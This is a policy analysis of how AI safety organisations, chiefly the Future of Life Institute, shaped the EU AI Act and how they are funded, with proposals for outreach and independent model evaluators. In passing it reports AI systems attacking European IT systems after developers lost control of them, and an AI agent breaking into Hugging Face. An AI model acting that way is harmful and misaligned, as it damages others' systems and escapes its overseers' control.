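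The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, opened a Brussels office in mid-2021, soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act. It published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. According to a reader's notes (*FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*), the paper called for attention to future as well as present risks, stronger fundamental rights and more support for innovation. Its examples included an existing problem with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with violence.

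Six days later, researchers linked to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published comments in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). One of the six researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the AI Act's Scientific Panel.

FLI's EU team still had only two people in January 2022, according to Brakel and Uuk in *AMA*. That March, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, spoke by video at a European Parliament hearing. The draft Act then would have exempted general-purpose AI. Jones (2022) reports in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* that Tegmark wanted such AI to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

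According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022), FLI argued in a longer paper in May that general-purpose AI spreads to new uses faster than the EU can pass laws, so the Act should cover it by default. FLI also argued that the creators of these systems should share responsibility with the European companies that use them. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) also cites a warning from ALLAI, a group that promotes responsible AI, that leaving these systems out of the Act could stifle innovation. A legislator could accept these arguments without being worried about human extinction.

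By September 2022, the Council's draft had been extended to cover general-purpose systems. ChatGPT came out that November, so public alarm about chatbots can't explain that addition, although it probably helped to keep the rules in the Act later. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico profile, credits FLI with influencing some of the Act's most disputed parts against the wishes of Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and sometimes "a bit too worried about technology".

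The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act* announced a demand similar to FLI's, with more than 50 signatories. Its lead signatories included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction risk. This range of support made it hard for officials to dismiss the request as one group's obsession, but it also makes it harder to say how much FLI achieved by itself.

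The Council's draft explicitly included open-source systems, which alarmed GitHub. FLI's success may therefore have helped create the problem that open-source lobbyists spent the next year trying to solve.

| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | FLI, May 2022 | Mostly granted: duties for general-purpose models, with relief for open ones |
| Apply the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to it | Tegmark, March 2022 | Partly granted: testing and cybersecurity duties for models with systemic risk |
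| Make creators share responsibility with companies that use their models | FLI, May 2022 | Partly granted: creators must supply information, unless the model is open-source |
| Ban more kinds of manipulation than "subliminal" ones | FLI, 2022 | Granted where the manipulation causes or is likely to cause significant harm |

### The Code of Practice and the letter of November 2026

Safety researchers were closer to the drafting of the Code of Practice than open-source volunteers were to the drafting of either law. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs. The director of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) also worked on the Code, according to an OECD profile, *Charbel-Raphael Segerie*. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British security think tank RUSI, found promising advances in risk management in the first drafts.

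In March 2025, Benifei and Artigas, who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the Spanish presidency, asked the responsible Commission vice-president to reject the Code if it did not protect health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). That month's draft still included the risks that safety researchers stress most, but it no longer required developers to assess large-scale discrimination, a risk rights groups cared about.

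In November 2026, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain turned to enforcement and wrote to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk, whose newsletter FLI publishes, summarises the letter.

The signatories argued that models had acquired dangerous hacking abilities that year and that AI systems had attacked European IT systems after developers lost control of them. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with every measure the Act allows, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results, because the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They supported a Canadian proposal for an international Technology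 Stability Board and argued that all this would benefit European companies.

The request for verification is the strongest. A provider calculates for itself whether a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold, and an understated figure could keep the model out of the strictest rules. The Commission can already demand information and evaluate models, but it needs staff and equipment to use these powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism in October of the pace of enforcement and the resources for it.

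The demand for the full range of penalties needs more care. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, and a fine that a court later annulled would weaken the AI Office. The European Council can't order the Commission to open a case, though its members can press for a larger budget. Some members already agree with part of the letter. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

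### Who pays the safety organisations?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Its *Financial Statements* show that 99% of its revenue came from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million. The foundation is a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director.

The accounts don't show whose money Lightcone holds. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* names Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as its largest donor by far and says that part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment. The 99% may therefore be mostly earlier donations moving between related organisations.

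The Future Society is much smaller. Its income grew from $755,000 in 2021 to $3.4 million in 2024, almost all of it from contributions, according to tax filings reproduced in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc*. Kindora's *FUTURE SOCIETY INC* includes $1.8 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and $155,000 from FLI among the grants it lists, but those grants add up to less than half of Kindora's own total. Wealthy people often give through accounts at community foundations, so these records may not name the original donors.

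The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million across the AI safety field in 2025, over 70% of what the listed funders gave. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The bulletin forecasts $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Groups that accept the foundation's money and then comment on rules for OpenAI will have an obvious conflict of interest.

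Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They object to two schools of thought behind much of this giving. Effective altruism tries to do the most good by calculation, and longtermism gives great weight to the far future. In their view, both receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley, and both draw attention away from discrimination and other present harms and towards disasters whose likelihood nobody can measure. They name FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations.

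FLI replies that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or AI developers, and that Buterin has no role in its decisions. Jaan Tallinn, another donor, does sit on its five-member board and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors.

Buterin's own behaviour supports FLI on this point, since a donor who controlled FLI would not need to criticise it in public. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he said his gift does not mean he agrees with FLI's current politics. Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying* adds his warning that well-funded lobbying could lead to pressure to ban open-source AI. But because FLI can ignore its largest donor and has no voting members, it answers to hardly anyone outside its board.

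Rights groups also rely on a few funders. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) found that the groups it supports relied heavily on three foundations, especially for their basic costs. Several worried that those foundations might change their priorities. It is therefore reasonable to ask any of these groups for evidence, but not to ignore that evidence because of who funds them.

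### What carries over from the open-source record?

The maintainer of a date library who read the draft CRA could say which duty would apply to them and how much of a burden it would be. Safety organisations, by contrast, bear little of the harm from a bad AI rule. If the rule is too weak, the people harmed may never have heard of it.

The incidents of 2026 make this easier to overcome, because some of those affected can now speak from experience. Hugging Face and curl's maintainer aren't safety organisations, but Hugging Face can describe a break-in by an AI agent, and the maintainer can describe the work of checking AI-generated reports. Safety groups would do well to bring such people to meetings with officials, even those they disagree with about open weights.

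The safety groups' aim is also harder to achieve. Legislators could exempt maintainers and keep their law, whereas a new safety duty costs a few rich companies money, and those companies will fight it. The duties for general-purpose models now exist, so removing them would take another change in the law. But weak enforcement would have much the same effect without a vote, so safety groups have to follow procedural texts. The Future of Life Institute has done this, for example in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

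Companies were reliable allies of open-source developers, but their support for AI safety is harder to judge. In 2025 senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a call for red lines on AI organised by CeSIA, The Future Society and CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'* (Forsdick, 2026) reports that European leaders from Anthropic and Microsoft also joined calls for a slowdown.

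In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's objection that the call lacked enforcement power.

Support for outside verification is a better test of an ally, since verification would cost companies money and reduce their control. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft opposed it in 2023 and that the US government suggested outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Companies may disagree about this in future, because a developer that already pays for outside tests would lose little from a rule that made its competitors pay too. Such a split could help AI safety groups, since open-source groups did well when industry was divided.

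The open-source campaigners also knew things that officials did not, such as how a foundation relates to its projects. Safety researchers know how to test models, but AI developers know far more about the models they build, including what went wrong in training. Outsiders can study open-weight models most freely, though many of the strongest models are closed. Researchers are most useful when they produce something officials can check, such as a test that anyone can repeat on a downloaded model.

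Maintainers' last advantage over safety groups is that manufacturers need their help, and an unpaid maintainer can stop giving it. AI companies can also threaten to withdraw. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that the company would leave the EU if it couldn't comply, though he later took back the threat. Safety researchers who refused to advise the AI Office would mainly hurt their own cause, although a resignation could embarrass officials once.

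### Outreach and impact assessments

The Commission could seek out people it rarely hears from, as it did with small and medium-sized firms (SMEs) before the CRA. That effort got few replies, and a similar one on AI might also get few, but there is a large imbalance to correct. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

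Safety organisations need such outreach least, because they are few and already have offices in Brussels. It would help hospital security staff or volunteer maintainers more. Officials might favour people who agree with them when choosing whom to invite, but publishing a list of invitations would reveal this with little effort.

Fermigier proposed in 2024 that the EU assess how any technology law might affect open source, and consult the Commission's open-source office and outside groups. For the CRA, this would probably have revealed the problem with support contracts before the proposal was published. But it would have missed the steward role and the relief for open AI models, because legislators added them later. The Commission can also skip its own procedures to save time, as EDRi and others accused it of doing with the 2026 amendment to the AI Act.

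An assessment of this kind would also look mainly at what a rule costs developers. To be fair to everyone else, it should also cover what people lose when legislators remove a duty. For rare disasters, any numerical estimate of that loss would be close to a guess, and Müller and Spielkamp's objection to false precision would apply. A written account of who might be harmed and how would be less misleading.

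Fermigier also wants a review board of officials, industry experts and interest groups to check final drafts. This is less attractive because the review would come after the political deal, delay the law and give well-funded lobbyists another chance to reopen it.

### Paying people to take part, and reserving seats

The EU's grants to consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups for standards work have helped modestly. Two of the groups lead parts of the work on AI standards. Similar grants could pay for the time of people who have the knowledge but no employer willing to pay for them to attend meetings.

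FLI would not need or accept such a grant. It refuses government money, and it spent about $19.5 million in 2025, not counting its grants to charities. Smaller groups would benefit more, but some are also wary of government money. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, says in *Our funding* that it does not accept primary funding from governments or companies.

The main argument against paying groups is that they may become dependent on the officials they are supposed to criticise. A new political majority could also cut funding to groups it dislikes. EDRi (2026) addressed the same problem in its proposal for a European open-source software fund by keeping politicians out of the grant decisions. It named Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency and the Dutch NLnet Foundation as possible independent partners. Private money can also create dependence. EDRi points out that Mozilla, which makes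 the Firefox browser, depends almost entirely on payments from its competitor Google.

An arm's-length fund with grants lasting several years would reduce the risk but not remove it. The fund should also pay individuals by the day, because a maintainer with two hours a month to spare can't set up an organisation just to apply for a grant.

Reserved seats for non-commercial members would guarantee them a place regardless of who else applied. The AI Act's Advisory Forum partly works this way, but a seat helps little if the body first meets too late to comment on a law, as the Forum did with the 2026 amendment. Large companies can also outvote members in reserved seats, as may happen in the Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group.

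Adding seats can also slow decisions. If the AI Office had to consult a large forum before every information request, companies could benefit from each delay. Non-commercial members should therefore have guaranteed seats where officials write guidelines and standards, but no role in individual cases. Someone would still have to decide what "non-commercial" means, and safety and rights groups might compete for the same seats.

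### Published reasons for accepting or rejecting input

ETSI's promise to publish its decision on every comment on its CRA drafts is the best working example of how to respond to outside input. Outsiders can learn from those decisions which arguments fail and why. A similar record for the Code of Practice could have shown why the chairs removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks.

Writing reasons for each submission takes time that officials could spend on enforcement. The Code's drafters received hundreds of submissions, and lobbyists can now produce thousands more with AI. Officials under pressure may write the same generic reply to each one. It would be better to answer each distinct argument once, however many people make it. This would also remove the incentive to send the same letter a hundred times.

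### A legal role for independent evaluators

The CRA's steward category is a useful precedent because legislators created it for organisations that did not fit the existing legal categories. Independent evaluators of AI models are in a similar position. They are neither model providers nor public authorities, so their access usually depends on the developer's permission.

SaferAI did not finish its cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model constantly refused. Refusing is good behaviour towards a stranger, but it leaves the model's underlying abilities unmeasured. An evaluator with a legal right of access could ask for a version without the refusals. In return, the evaluator would have to protect the model, keep trade secrets and report serious dangers to the AI Office.

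Article 92 of the AI Act already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. But these experts can act only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model, and evaluators who find a problem on their own initiative have no comparable right.

Unlike the steward, this role would give outsiders rights against powerful companies, which would resist it with some good arguments. Giving more people access to an unprotected model makes a leak more likely, and customers might conclude from a favourable report that a model is safer than it is. Evaluators paid by developers might be afraid of losing a client, while those paid by a safety charity might be too eager to find danger. Few people have the skills, and many of them have worked for the companies they would examine.

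A small pilot would be a sensible start. The AI Office could accredit a few evaluators, pay them from a common fee on providers of models with systemic risk, and assign them so that no company chooses its own evaluator. Legislators should then define "evaluator" in the articles and check the definition in every language, to avoid disputes like the one over the definition of a steward.
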